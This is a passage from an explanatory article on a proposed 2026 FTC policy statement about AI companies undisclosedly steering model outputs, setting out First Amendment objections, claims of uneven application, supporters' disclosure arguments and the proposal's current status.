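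The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, defends AI-made art and video as expression and model design as an editorial choice. This argument suits image generators well, because deciding how to depict a doctor resembles an illustrator's or magazine editor's decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a private company's choices in selecting and presenting other people's speech can be protected expression. The justices didn't decide whether training an AI system is also protected, and Sayyed treats the question as open.

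The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter predicts, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This is a good reply if the agency sues over a specific false promise. It is much less convincing if the FTC has inferred the promise from slogans, because the agency would then have little to judge except the pictures, and would have to say how the doctors in a company's images should have looked.

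Critics also doubt that the FTC would apply the theory evenly. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples of improper aims are all left-leaning, such as "equity", correcting "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", while undisclosed safety refusals are exempt. Yet a hidden safety rule can also keep users from getting what they asked for. Sayyed proposes applying one standard to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics. A secret instruction to draw only male doctors would then get the same scrutiny as one to vary the doctors' gender.

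The FTC has little evidence for its claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, its main support is one news report about an employee's remarks. OpenAI's hidden edits to DALL-E 2 prompts would have been stronger evidence of undisclosed steering. Sayyed suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and how often steering happens.

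Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board said the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny", and Congress then cut back the FTC's powers.

### The case for the proposal

Supporters think hidden influences on AI are a consumer protection problem because users can't detect them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, called the proposal "an important step". FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people increasingly rely on AI for news, health guidance and election information without knowing which sources influenced the answer. It cites its own finding that American language models overuse state-aligned media when answering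 questions about international conflicts.

FDD wants the FTC to go further and have companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on material from a hostile government. It says this wouldn't require companies to judge whether the material is true or to stop citing it. That partly answers EFF's objection, because an agency can require a company to name its sources without ruling on what is accurate. The equivalent for images would be to require companies to disclose instructions about race or sex, which the government could do without deciding what share of the doctors in images should be women.

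FDD's proposal also shows how broadly the theory could apply. Most of the influence it describes comes from foreign governments that fill the web with their own material, not from deliberate steering by an AI company. If companies had to disclose every important influence on their training data, they would also have to disclose that stock photographs can lead their models to show most judges as men. Users might benefit from knowing that, but the FTC's distinction between steering and technical limits would largely disappear.

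Sayyed, a critic of the proposal, agrees with its supporters that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that buried disclaimers aren't enough, and that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its aims differ materially from what they expect. Arnold & Porter suggests that some businesses may welcome the proposal because they would like a federal argument against the growing variety of state AI laws.

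### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register's record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives no effective date. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the comments. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn the statement, or brought a case that relies on it.

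The FTC could sue an image company under Section 5 without finishing the statement, because the law already applies. The judge would interpret Section 5 independently, since the Supreme Court told courts in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A ruling on Colorado's new law may take longer. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's attorney general has agreed not to enforce it until the state finishes writing the detailed rules and a federal court decides on a request to block it, according to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law*.
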